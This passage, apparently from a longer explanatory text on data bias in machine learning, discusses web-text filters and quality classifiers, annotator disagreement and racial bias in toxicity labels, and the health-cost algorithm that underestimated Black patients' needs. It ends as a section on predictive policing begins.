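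The Central American figure also comes from the blocklist and the guardrails, while the other three filters each flagged at most 8.1 percent of those sentences. Stranisci and colleagues don't give a cause or the number of sentences. Many of the sentences may have come from a few sites with sexual advertisements, which could explain why a list of sexual words flagged nearly all of them. If so, the figure would reflect the content of those sites more than how filters treat Central Americans.

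To compare the filters with human judgement, two linguistics students decided whether they would remove each of 500 sentences. They would have kept 88.5 percent of the text that the filters flagged. This is not a general error rate, because the researchers deliberately oversampled sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, where mistaken flags are probably more common. Two students also cannot represent the range of opinion on what is harmful. Still, Dodge and colleagues similarly found that most of the pages C4's blocklist removed were not largely sexual.

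### Why developers filter

Developers have good reasons to filter despite these losses. A smaller dataset costs less to train on, and a well-chosen one produces a better model. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Yu and colleagues in which a simulated crawler used a quality classifier to choose pages. Training on those pages gave 95.3 percent of the performance of the best possible selection, compared with 78.1 percent for pages chosen at random.

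Research by Longpre and colleagues, cited by Stranisci and colleagues, found that filtering out toxic text also makes models less likely to produce unsafe text but lowers their benchmark scores. Word blocklists are harder to justify than filtering in general, because they remove medical pages and miss hateful pages that avoid the listed words. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using them, but *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes lists of banned words and websites as a popular method. Classifiers can take context into account, but some learn from toxicity labels that reflect the annotators' biases.

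### The quality score as a proxy

Ostendorff, who works at the Common Crawl Foundation, calls a quality score "only a proxy for downstream benchmark performance". Benchmarks are in turn a proxy for how useful a model is to its users. A filter can therefore serve a group poorly because the group's text differs from the chosen examples or because the benchmarks do not test what its members need.

Deas and colleagues point out that common benchmarks draw on exam questions and video captions, which are unlikely to contain African American Language. A developer who removed every page in the dialect might therefore see no drop in the scores used to choose the filter. Selecting pages that resemble the filter's reference text also does not always improve benchmark results. Gao (2021), cited by Gururangan and colleagues, found that applying a GPT-3-style filter very strictly made models worse at some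 tasks.

Current quality classifiers differ sharply in which pages they rate highly. Ostendorff compared several trained on English examples. The one from DCLM, a project on choosing training data, gave the typical non-English site a score of 0.29 and the typical English site 0.0005. A classifier from Nvidia's Nemotron-CC corpus scored English sites higher, giving the typical non-English site 0.37 and the typical English site 0.49. A developer who applied either classifier to multilingual text could greatly change its mix of languages without intending to.

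Ostendorff suggests using such scores during the crawl itself. The crawler would sample three pages from each site, then fetch more from the sites that scored well. In his simulations, this yielded up to 7.8 times as many high-scoring pages per page fetched as crawling every site to the same depth. It would save a lot of crawling, but the archive itself would then favor pages the classifier scores highly. Researchers who distrust one filter can now return to Common Crawl and apply another, which would be harder if the first filter had already shaped what was collected.

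### A filter for images

Developers also filter image collections with trained models. For DataComp, a public project for comparing training datasets, researchers used CLIP to score how well each web image matched its caption and kept the top 30 percent. They chose this method because it gave the best results on tests such as ImageNet. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) ran the filter on 12.8 million image-caption pairs. It kept 48 percent of the pairs with English captions, and it was more likely to discard pairs whose captions mentioned LGBTQ+ identities or whose images came from non-Western websites.

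The filter also widened an existing gap between men and women. Hong and colleagues used Amazon's face-analysis program to infer sex in a sample of pictures with a single face. It counted 42.1 percent more male faces than female ones before filtering and 63.9 percent more afterwards. The exact figures are uncertain because the program had performed poorly on darker-skinned women in the follow-up to Gender Shades. A second method gave a smaller difference in the same direction.

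These audits show whose text or pictures the filters remove, but not how much worse a model becomes for those people, because none of them compared a model trained with a filter to one trained without it. Pouget and colleagues made that comparison for English captions.

When a filter's code is public, outsiders can rerun it, remove one step and see what that step discarded. Dodge and colleagues could therefore examine the 30 million pages that C4's blocklist removed, whereas Gururangan and colleagues had to study a reconstruction of GPT-3's filter. Publishing removal rates by group, as Stranisci and colleagues recommend, would have let C4's makers see the difference between removal rates of 42 and 6.2 percent before they trained a model, and try a narrower list. But these rates are only as accurate as the software that assigns pages to groups, and the dialect classifier was wrong about most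 of the texts that Deas and colleagues checked. Removal rates also can't show whether the discarded pages were worth keeping, or whether losing them harmed anyone. Answering those questions requires reading a sample of the pages and testing models trained with and without them.

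## Toxicity labels and the people who assign them

Unlike word blocklists, the toxicity classifiers that filter web text learn what counts as abuse from examples that people have labelled, as do the programs that websites use to find abusive comments. But people often disagree about what is abusive.

### How a post gets its label

Developers collect posts, write guidelines that define the possible labels, and hire annotators, often through crowdwork websites that offer short paid tasks. Each annotator reads a post and picks a label. Most projects collect only three to five ratings of each item, according to *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). Developers then usually record the most common answer as the truth.

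Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two collections of tweets that many researchers have used to train abuse detectors. The first, published in 2017, began with a search for 1,000 terms from Hatebase, a list of slurs. At least three crowdworkers labelled each of its approximately 25,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive or neither. For the second, published in 2018, five crowdworkers labelled each of about 100,000 tweets as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these.

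Developers who record a majority vote as the truth assume that every post has one right label and that any careful annotator can see it. Those who show annotators only the text also assume that its meaning doesn't depend on who wrote it. But "queer" can be a friendly word among gay people and an insult from an outsider. Agreement among annotators is often modest. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports that the annotators of one hate-speech dataset, HateXplain, scored 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

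### What a majority vote does to a minority view

Suppose 20 percent of people find a text offensive, and five annotators chosen at random label it. The majority says "offensive" only if three, four or all five of them do. The chance of that is:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.0512 + 0.0064 + 0.0003 ≈ 5.8 percent

If a fifth of people find a text offensive and a majority vote of five annotators decides its label, the dataset will record the text as harmless about 94 percent of the time, without showing that anyone objects to it. More annotators make this worse, since the chance of an "offensive" label falls from 10.4 percent with three annotators to 1.2 percent with eleven. Voting also exaggerates majority views. If 60 percent of annotators find a text offensive, a vote of five will label it offensive 68 percent of the time.

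How much this matters depends on who the 20 percent are. If they have little in common, the majority's answer may be a fair summary. But they may be the people the text insults, or the only ones who recognise a coded insult, and then majority voting discards the best-informed answers. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, concludes that majority voting typically favours a Western, white and male perspective. Which perspective it favours depends on who the annotators are, since it would favour any group that made up most of them.

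### Dialect and the label "offensive"

To find out how annotators treated African American English, Sap and colleagues used the dialect classifier that Dodge and colleagues later applied to C4. The more likely a tweet was to be in the dialect, the more likely it was to be labeled "offensive" in the 2017 collection (correlation 0.42) or "abusive" in the 2018 one (0.35). No single word accounted for either correlation.

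The correlations alone do not prove that the annotators were wrong, because a search that starts from slurs might turn up unusually hostile tweets in one dialect. Sap and colleagues assume that tweets are equally toxic on average across dialects, but acknowledge that checking this would require a deep understanding of social norms.

They then trained a model on each collection. The first model wrongly flagged 46.3 percent of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0 percent of those in the English associated with white Americans. For the second model, the corresponding rates for the label "abusive" were 26.0 and 4.5 percent. They calculated these rates by treating the annotators' labels as correct. If the annotators had labelled harmless dialect tweets as offensive, the models' true error rates would be higher.

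The first model was more accurate on African American English (94.3 percent) than on white-aligned English (87.5 percent), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem. Accuracy was probably higher because annotators had labelled most of the tweets in African American English offensive, so a model that flagged nearly all of them usually matched the labels.

The same model was also 1.5 times as likely to label a tweet offensive when its author self-identified as African American rather than white. This comparison does not depend on the dialect classifier, though it includes only 374 African American authors. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found a bias in the same direction in all five Twitter datasets they tested, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026).

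Commercial software had the same problem. Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector from Google's sister company Jigsaw, gave a toxicity score of 6 percent to "I saw him yesterday" and 95 percent to "I saw his ass yesterday", a harmless equivalent in African American English. The service will close at the end of 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

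### Telling annotators who is speaking

Sap and colleagues also tested whether annotators would label tweets differently if they knew more about the author. They gave 1,351 tweets from the two collections to three separate groups of crowdworkers. One group saw only the text, one also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and one also saw the author's likely race, inferred from the dialect. The table shows the percentage of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

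| Information given | Could offend someone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5 | 26.9 |
| Text and likely dialect | 33.1 | 23.2 |
| Text and likely race | 30.1 | 18.0 |

Both kinds of information made annotators less likely to think a tweet could offend someone, but only information about race clearly changed whether they were offended themselves.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of knowing the dialect, because the two informed groups also read in their instructions that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them. Some annotators may have followed this hint or wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. About 75 percent of the annotators were white, so the results may not hold for a different pool. Even so, annotators labeled the same tweets differently depending on the instructions, which means the original labels partly reflect how the task was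 set.

### Annotators' beliefs

In a later paper, *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues looked for differences between annotators. They asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts, then used questionnaires to measure their political leanings and beliefs. Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57), while those who thought hate speech more harmful tended to rate the same posts as more racist (0.53). Race mattered less than these beliefs, with Black participants rating the posts' offensiveness at an average of 3.85 on a five-point scale and white participants at 3.59.

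The results for posts in African American English were much weaker. Participants with more racist beliefs were slightly more likely to rate these posts as racist, but the correlation of 0.09 accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in ratings. Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts. In a second study, with 571 posts and 173 annotators, conservatives rated posts in the dialect as somewhat more offensive and more racist. Removing prejudiced annotators would therefore probably improve labels on anti-Black posts more than labels on posts in the dialect.

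Sap and colleagues also compared Perspective's scores with the annotators' ratings. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated more strongly with the ratings of annotators who held more racist beliefs (0.29) than with the ratings of those who held fewer (0.17), though a difference this large could be due to chance.

### Keeping every rating

One remedy is to publish all the ratings instead of a single label. For DICES, Aroyo and colleagues recruited 123 Americans, roughly balanced by race, age and gender, to each judge all 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. Safety experts also labelled the conversations, and disagreed with the raters' majority on 34 percent of them. In most of these cases, the experts thought the conversation was unsafe and the majority did not. A developer who thinks the majority is too lenient can apply another rule to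 the same ratings, such as treating a conversation as unsafe if 30 percent of any group rate it unsafe.

Collecting enough ratings to compare groups of annotators is expensive, and a comparison based on fewer ratings may not reveal much. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, studied a dataset with more than 17,000 annotators but only five ratings per comment. For many comments, no possible grouping of the annotators explained the split in opinion. But their method needs groups of at least three, and five people can form only 16 of these, so the result is weak evidence that the disagreement was random. They estimate that 20 annotators per comment are usually enough. Across four datasets, gender and race consistently explained part of the disagreement.

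Another way to use individual ratings is to estimate how strict each annotator is. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use a model in which the odds of an annotator choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers depend on four quantities:

log odds = comment's hatefulness − question's difficulty − annotator's threshold − threshold between the two answers

An annotator whose threshold is 0.7 higher has about half the odds of choosing the more hateful answer. The model can correct for this, but it assumes that each annotator's threshold stays the same from comment to comment. People who are lenient towards anti-Black posts and strict about African American English do not fit that assumption, so developers also need to check whether thresholds change with the subject.

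### Predicting each annotator's answer

In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) trained a model to predict the label each annotator would give a post. They used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each labelled by at least three of 18 annotators. Most of the model is shared across annotators, so it learns from all the posts, but it has a separate output for each annotator. It combines the 18 predictions by majority vote only at the end.

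The model matched the annotators' majority label better than one trained on majority labels alone, with an F1 score of 59.5 compared with 57.3. It wrongly labeled fewer posts as hate speech but missed more actual hate speech. On a second dataset, it did better on two of six emotions and worse on four, though the results largely overlapped. Training on the Gab posts took about 22 minutes, compared with 20 for the ordinary model.

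A clearer benefit is that the model can predict disagreement. When its 18 predictions were split, people tended to disagree too, and the model was more likely to be wrong. A website could send such posts to a human moderator. But the model can only reproduce the views of the annotators it learned from, so if none of the 18 understands a dialect, its predictions will not reflect an understanding of it.

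### Recruiting from the group concerned

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Black, Muslim and LGBTQ+ people. Three members of the group concerned and three outsiders rated each post. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5 percent of posts. Outsiders more often saw harm where members saw none, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people. The reverse was true for posts about Asian people, so the same correction to outsiders' ratings would not work for every group.

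They then trained the same model on different labels and tested it on 669 posts, using the members' labels as the correct answers. Accuracy was 72.3 percent with outsiders' labels, 74.9 percent with a majority vote of members and outsiders, and 75.2 percent with members' labels only, a difference of about two posts between the last two. Developers may therefore get most of the benefit if half of the annotators are members, at least on a test like this one. A language model wrote the posts, which were about the groups rather than in their dialects, so the experiment does not show whether recruiting dialect speakers would fix the errors in the tweet collections. Sap and colleagues found no racial difference in ratings of dialect, which is a reason to doubt that it would.

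### The case for one label

Some disagreement is error, and keeping every rating keeps those errors too. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their 123 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. They left open how to separate the remaining mistakes from sincere differences of opinion. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026), which concerns how sentences relate to each other, warns that annotators sometimes misread a text.

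But error does not explain all of the disagreement. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites research in which people judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their disagreement persisted as researchers collected more ratings, and noise alone could not account for it. The link between raters' beliefs and their ratings of anti-Black posts is also far too strong to come from careless clicking.

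A website also needs one rule, because it must either remove a comment or leave it up, and users can reasonably expect it to treat similar comments alike. Even Davani and colleagues end with a single combined label. These are good reasons to make one decision about each comment, but weaker reasons to let the majority of a crowdwork pool make it. A company could decide openly whose objections should count for which kinds of post, and individual ratings would help it see the consequences of that choice. Detailed guidelines alone are not enough, since Sap and colleagues note that some datasets still show a bias against African American English even though their annotators followed detailed definitions.

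### Language models as annotators

Developers and researchers increasingly use language models to label text. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) gave 19 models pairs of texts with the same content, one in standard American English and the other in African American English. Eighteen models were more likely to label the African American English version toxic, and the average gap across all 19 was 9 percentage points. Because the content was matched, this is stronger evidence of bias against the dialect itself than the correlations in the tweet collections. The toxicity test used only 20 pairs, which Törnberg constructed, and the newest models tested date from 2025, so the size of the gap in current models is uncertain.

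Language models can still be useful annotators. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. For women, one model's estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own answers. This is partly because a handful of yes-or-no answers is a very noisy measure. If 20 percent of a group object to a comment, the average of five members' answers will typically be off by about 18 percentage points (the square root of 0.2 × 0.8 / 5). Amin and colleagues expect models to do worse on small or rarely discussed groups, because the models have less text about those groups to learn from.

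Combining several models would not remove a bias against a dialect if nearly all of them share it. Sachdeva and Boudol found that nine recent models ranked comments by hatefulness much as people did (a correlation of 0.92) but had a higher threshold for labelling a comment as dehumanising or as a call for violence.

An average can also hide poor agreement with particular groups. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a method for deciding whether a model can stand in for human annotators, approved four models when it compared them with all the DICES raters together. Only one of the four passed for every one of 13 demographic groups, though the others failed narrowly, mostly on agreement with Latino raters. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) built profiles of models from four datasets. With three of the datasets, the models agreed least with men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa, but with the fourth the pattern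 varied between models.

In 2018, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed that the makers of language datasets describe their annotators, including their age, gender, race or ethnicity, first language and training. Such a description of the two tweet collections could have shown whether the crowdworkers were mostly white and whether any had training in African American English. Developers could then have hired people who knew the dialect, or given annotators more context, before anyone trained a model on the labels. But the description would not have covered annotators' beliefs, which predicted ratings of anti-Black posts better than race did. Sap and colleagues recommend reporting beliefs as well. A summary of the annotators also cannot show who was outvoted on a particular tweet, which requires the individual ratings, or determine whose judgement a website should follow.

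## Health costs used as a measure of health needs

Developers can avoid many of the problems of annotation by taking labels from existing records, such as insurance claims. Claims are plentiful and leave little room for differences of opinion. But insurers keep them to pay bills, so a label taken from them may not measure what a developer intends. In the best-known example, US hospitals used predictions of how much patients' care would cost to help decide who most needed extra care.

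High-risk care management programs give people with complex illnesses extra care, including more attention from nurses and additional appointments. These programs are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use commercial algorithms to choose patients. By industry estimates, they apply such algorithms to about 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined one of the largest and found that it underestimated the needs of Black patients.

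### Equal scores, unequal health

The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including each patient's age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, to produce a risk score for the following year. The hospital in the study automatically marked patients for enrolment in the program if they scored above the 97th percentile, and prompted their doctors to consider it if they scored above the 55th.

Outside researchers can rarely examine a commercial algorithm directly, but Obermeyer and colleagues had this algorithm's inputs and scores, along with the patients' medical records. They could therefore compare each score with the patient's actual health in the year the score covered. Their main sample, from 2013 to 2015, included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified only as white.

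At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Measurements such as blood tests also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Earlier research on diabetes suggests that the difference in blood sugar alone would mean a 30 percent difference in death rates.

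Black patients were much sicker than white patients, with an average of 1.90 chronic conditions compared with 1.20. A simple head count would not have revealed that the program underserved them, because they made up 11.9 percent of the sample but 17.7 percent of those selected automatically.

Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a program without the gap in health by replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Black patients' share of those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The simulation did not bring in sicker white patients from below the cutoff, so a program that took the sickest people would probably have a Black share below 46.5 percent, though still well above 17.7.

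### Accurate about cost, wrong about need

The algorithm's developers trained it to predict a patient's total medical costs in the coming year, and hospitals used the prediction as a measure of need. In a 2020 essay reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus point out that this measure is flawed because spending is, by definition, lower when people cannot get treatment.

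An invented example shows how this affects a score. Two patients have the same four chronic conditions. The first lives near a clinic and receives care that costs $2,500 a year for each condition. The second cannot easily take time off work, misses appointments and receives care that costs $1,750 a year for each condition.

first patient's cost: 4 × $2,500 = $10,000

second patient's cost: 4 × $1,750 = $7,000

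Suppose their costs stay the same the next year and the algorithm predicts both exactly. A program that takes everyone with a predicted cost of at least $9,000 will admit the first patient and turn away the second. Someone with the second patient's access to care would need six conditions to qualify, because five would cost only $8,750. The cost predictions are already correct, so neither more data nor a better model would change the outcome.

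The real algorithm was also calibrated for cost, meaning that Black and white patients with the same score had about the same average cost. At the median score, care cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5 percent of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year. Black patients therefore tended to be sicker than white patients with the same costs, so using cost to measure illness introduced a measurement bias that differed by race.

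A gap of $1,144 remained between Black and white patients with the same specific conditions, so different illnesses could explain only part of the difference. Everyone in the study was insured, so lack of insurance cannot explain it. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including poor transport, the demands of jobs and child care, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. They cite an experiment in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them a Black doctor. In the hospital's data, Black patients were sicker than white patients but made fewer outpatient visits (4.31 a year compared with 4.94). They made nearly twice as many emergency visits (0.35 compared with 0.19).

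The developers had left race out of the algorithm's inputs, but this did not help because the racial difference was in the label, and the remaining inputs, such as past costs, also reflect access to care. Adding race would probably have changed little. An algorithm trained on cost can use race only to predict cost more precisely, and Black and white patients with the same score already differed in cost by only 3 or 4 percent. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) similarly concludes that leaving out group identifiers generally does not remove disparities that arise from uncertain predictions and may make them worse.

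### Three labels, three groups of patients

To find out how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data. All three used the same method and excluded race, but one predicted total costs, one predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each model scored highest, among patients whose records were not used in training. All figures are percentages.

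| Label | Black share of top group | Share of all costs | Share of all avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1 | 16.5 | 18.7 | 10.5 |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0 | 14.2 | 21.5 | 13.0 |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7 | 12.1 | 18.2 | 14.8 |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. The new group accounted for about a quarter less of the hospital's spending but 41 percent more of its patients' chronic conditions. Its share of avoidable costs, which such a program has the best chance of reducing, hardly changed.

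Doctors could in principle have corrected the scores, since they decided many of the enrolments. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made this share 18.3 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions, again among patients with similar scores, would have made it 26.9 percent. The doctors' judgement therefore corrected the scores much less than a better label could have.

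### Work with the manufacturer

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which they do not name. The company repeated their study on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million commercially insured people. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients, so the bias was not limited to one hospital.

The researchers and the company then tried a new label, an index combining predicted health with predicted cost, and left the rest of the system unchanged. The excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758 conditions. The index still included cost, so a company can remove most of this bias without giving up cost prediction. The trial measured only how well scores matched recorded illness, not whether more Black patients would enrol or whether their health would improve.

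When the study appeared, the two sides were planning to build the change into a future version of the product. The NIHCM foundation, which funded the study, reported in *Research Insights* that the researchers also offered other organisations free help removing bias from their algorithms.

### Testing whether a measure captures the concept

Two of the researchers, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), argue in a later paper, *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, that algorithms trained on a mismeasured proxy can reproduce racial bias and spread it widely, and that this bias is harder to detect than other kinds. One reason is that the test labels contain the same error as the training labels, as with the factory inspectors' counts. In another health care example, from the original study, officials who judge hospitals by their death or readmission rates can penalise those that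 serve poorer patients.

Social scientists have long had methods for catching such errors. They call a quantity that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence, social status or need for care, a construct, and they test construct validity, which is how well a measure captures the intended construct. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) proposes that developers do the same. The table applies four of the tests it describes to the cost label.

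| Test | Question | Cost as a measure of need |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the values look plausible? | Yes, because sicker patients usually cost more |
| Content validity | Does the measure reflect the construct and nothing else? | No, because cost also reflects access to care |
| Discriminant validity | Is the measure free of patterns that the construct cannot explain? | No, because equally ill Black and white patients have different costs |
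| Predictive validity | Does the measure predict related facts that were not used to build it? | Only partly, because people with equal predicted costs differ in health |

Validity differs from reliability, which is whether repeated measurements agree. Jacobs and Wallach describe an unreliable system for rating teachers by their students' test scores, which gave an experienced New York teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Cost is not a valid measure of health need, but it can seem sound because insurers record it carefully.

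One test of validity compares a new measure with established measures of the same construct, but agreement proves little if the measures share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach warn of this in criminal justice, where many risk scores use arrest as a proxy for crime. The same problem arose in health care in 2016, when the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including the one in the hospital study, by how well they predicted cost. An algorithm could therefore do well in that comparison while ranking patients badly by need.

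The tests also require a sensible point of comparison. Jacobs and Wallach treat the 18 percent Black share of those selected as a warning sign because Black Americans have worse health on average. But that share was higher than Black patients' share of the sample, so it is suspicious only when compared with a separate measure of illness.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) is less confident in this approach. It argues that a conventional validity check would have approved the algorithm, because cost reliably measures how much care people use. This is correct if the person doing the check is trying to measure use of care. Jacobs and Wallach are trying to measure need, so cost fails their tests. Their tests can therefore catch a bad proxy only if someone has first stated what the label is supposed to represent.

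A developer also needs data on that construct, but perhaps not very much. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) reports that claims data from 1,024 patients, half of them Black and half white, were enough for a method called AEquity to identify the least biased of the same three kinds of label. This sample was 3 percent of the available data. A hospital might therefore be able to compare labels before training a full model, though the method can only select from the labels it is given.

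### The case for predicting cost

In a talk, Mullainathan (2021) described the label as only the immediate cause of the bias and asked why the developers had chosen cost over health. One answer is convenience, since claims record costs in a standard form and there is no single accepted measure of health. Another is that saving money was part of the purpose. The hospital's patients were in "risk-based" contracts, which generally make a hospital bear some of the cost of care, so it had good reason to predict who would be expensive. Obermeyer and colleagues themselves call the choice reasonable.

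Even if the aim is to save money, total cost is a poor label. Evidence on these programs suggests that they do not lower spending overall. They work mainly by preventing medical crises, while spending on primary care and help at home goes up. A hospital that only wants savings should therefore look for avoidable costs. The model trained on total costs found 18.7 percent of these, compared with 21.5 percent for the model trained on avoidable costs. Moreover, the algorithm's stated goal was to identify complex health needs. A hospital that wants both savings and better health could use a combined index like the one the researchers tried with the manufacturer, but it would have to decide how much weight to give each aim.

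### Diagnoses depend on access too

The alternatives to cost have some of the same problem. A chronic condition enters a patient's record only after a doctor has diagnosed it, so people who rarely see a doctor will seem healthier than they are. In the invented example, if doctors had diagnosed only three of the second patient's four conditions, a count of diagnoses would understate her illness by 25 percent, compared with 30 percent for cost. The review *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) adds that diagnoses depend on clinicians' judgement and that devices can be biased. Pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, are less accurate for some racial groups than for others.

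If doctors miss more illness in Black patients than in white patients, the true gap in the hospital study was larger than the recorded 4.8 conditions against 3.8. Such underdiagnosis would strengthen the finding that the algorithm was biased, but weaken the case that counting diagnoses fully corrects the bias. The blood tests also support the finding, and they depend less on a doctor's opinion, although someone still has to order them.

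Avoidable costs may be distorted in the opposite direction. People who cannot easily see a family doctor may use emergency departments more, which raises their avoidable costs for the same level of illness. This might suit a program, because better routine care could help these patients, but the label then measures poor access as well as poor health.

Access to health care also affects a model's inputs. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) describes a stroke-prediction model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. None of these is relevant to strokes, but all are more likely to appear in the records of people who use a lot of health care. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) uses the care-management case to examine how the choice of inputs affects which patients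 an algorithm identifies. An input that mainly reflects access can make a prediction of cost more accurate but less useful as a guide to need.

None of these labels measures how much a patient would benefit from the program, which is what a hospital wants to know. Obermeyer and colleagues accept the usual assumption that people with the greatest needs benefit most. However, some very sick patients may gain much less from more appointments than some moderately ill patients would. Testing the assumption would require comparing similar patients with and without the extra care.

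### What has changed since 2019

There is little public evidence on whether this manufacturer or its competitors now sell algorithms with a different label. In 2024, *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* still described such tools as often designed to predict future medical spending. The manufacturer's cooperation shows that a repair was practical, but not that hospitals have adopted it.

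US law gives patients limited protection, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has recently reduced it. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids racial discrimination in programs that receive federal money, which include most hospitals. Under the disparate impact standard, a practice could count as discrimination if it harmed one racial group more than others without good reason, even if nobody intended this. A 2026 HHS rule eliminated that standard under Title VI, according to KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026). The old standard could have covered the cost label. The algorithm did not use race, and there is no sign that its developers meant to disadvantage anyone, so a regulator who had to prove intent would have little evidence.

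HHS had also issued a rule on clinical algorithms in 2024, under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. It prohibited hospitals from discriminating through tools that support decisions about patients, and required them to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, sex, age or similar characteristics as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. Hospitals that check only inputs could miss an algorithm whose only fault is the label it was trained to predict. Section 1557 relies on Title VI for its ban on racial discrimination, so the 2026 change may weaken this protection as well.

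A separate HHS office, ONC, certifies software for health records. In October 2026 it issued a rule that cuts 14 certification criteria and revises seven, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. The rule covers decision support, among other subjects, and most of it takes effect in late December 2026. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) presents the rule as a way to reduce the burden on developers and providers. With fewer federal requirements, hospitals that buy these algorithms will have to do more of the checking themselves.

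A record of the training data could have stated that the label was total spending, that it was used as a proxy for need, and that Black patients cost less than equally sick white patients. Researchers had known about that difference for at least two decades. One question on the 2022 checklist is whether a model's target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs or outcomes. An honest answer could have prompted the manufacturer to try other labels before selling the algorithm, or a hospital to compare the scores with diagnoses and blood tests it already had. Naming the label would not have been enough, because the industry openly predicted cost and actuaries judged models by how accurately they predicted it. A record also could not have shown the size of the gap at a particular hospital, counted illnesses that no doctor had diagnosed, or settled how a program should weigh savings against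 health.

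## Arrests used as a measure of crime

Police records are a proxy for crime, much as medical costs are a proxy for illness. They include a crime only if someone reports it or an officer discovers it, and the police then record it. Developers have used these records to train predictive policing programs, which forecast where crimes will happen so that a department can send patrols there, and risk assessment tools, which estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime.

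Victims and witnesses make about 80 percent of crime reports, and officers at the scene make about 6 percent, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). These shares vary by crime because burglary victims have good reason to call the police, while people involved in a drug sale usually do not. Drug records therefore depend heavily on where officers look. The police also reject some reports. In Kensington, they tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from white working-class residents, while people in racially mixed communities were less willing to complain.

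### Drug arrests in Oakland

Kristian Lum and William Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016) compares police records with an independent estimate of drug crime in Oakland, California. The estimate combines a simulated population that matches the city's demographics with a national health survey that asks about drug use. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests in 2010 were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, where most residents are non-white and have low incomes. These neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas.

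Lum and Isaac then ran an algorithm published by PredPol, one of the largest American vendors, on the city's drug records. It borrows from models of earthquakes and assumes that each crime temporarily raises the risk of another nearby:

predicted crime rate = area's background rate + a boost from each recent crime, which fades with time

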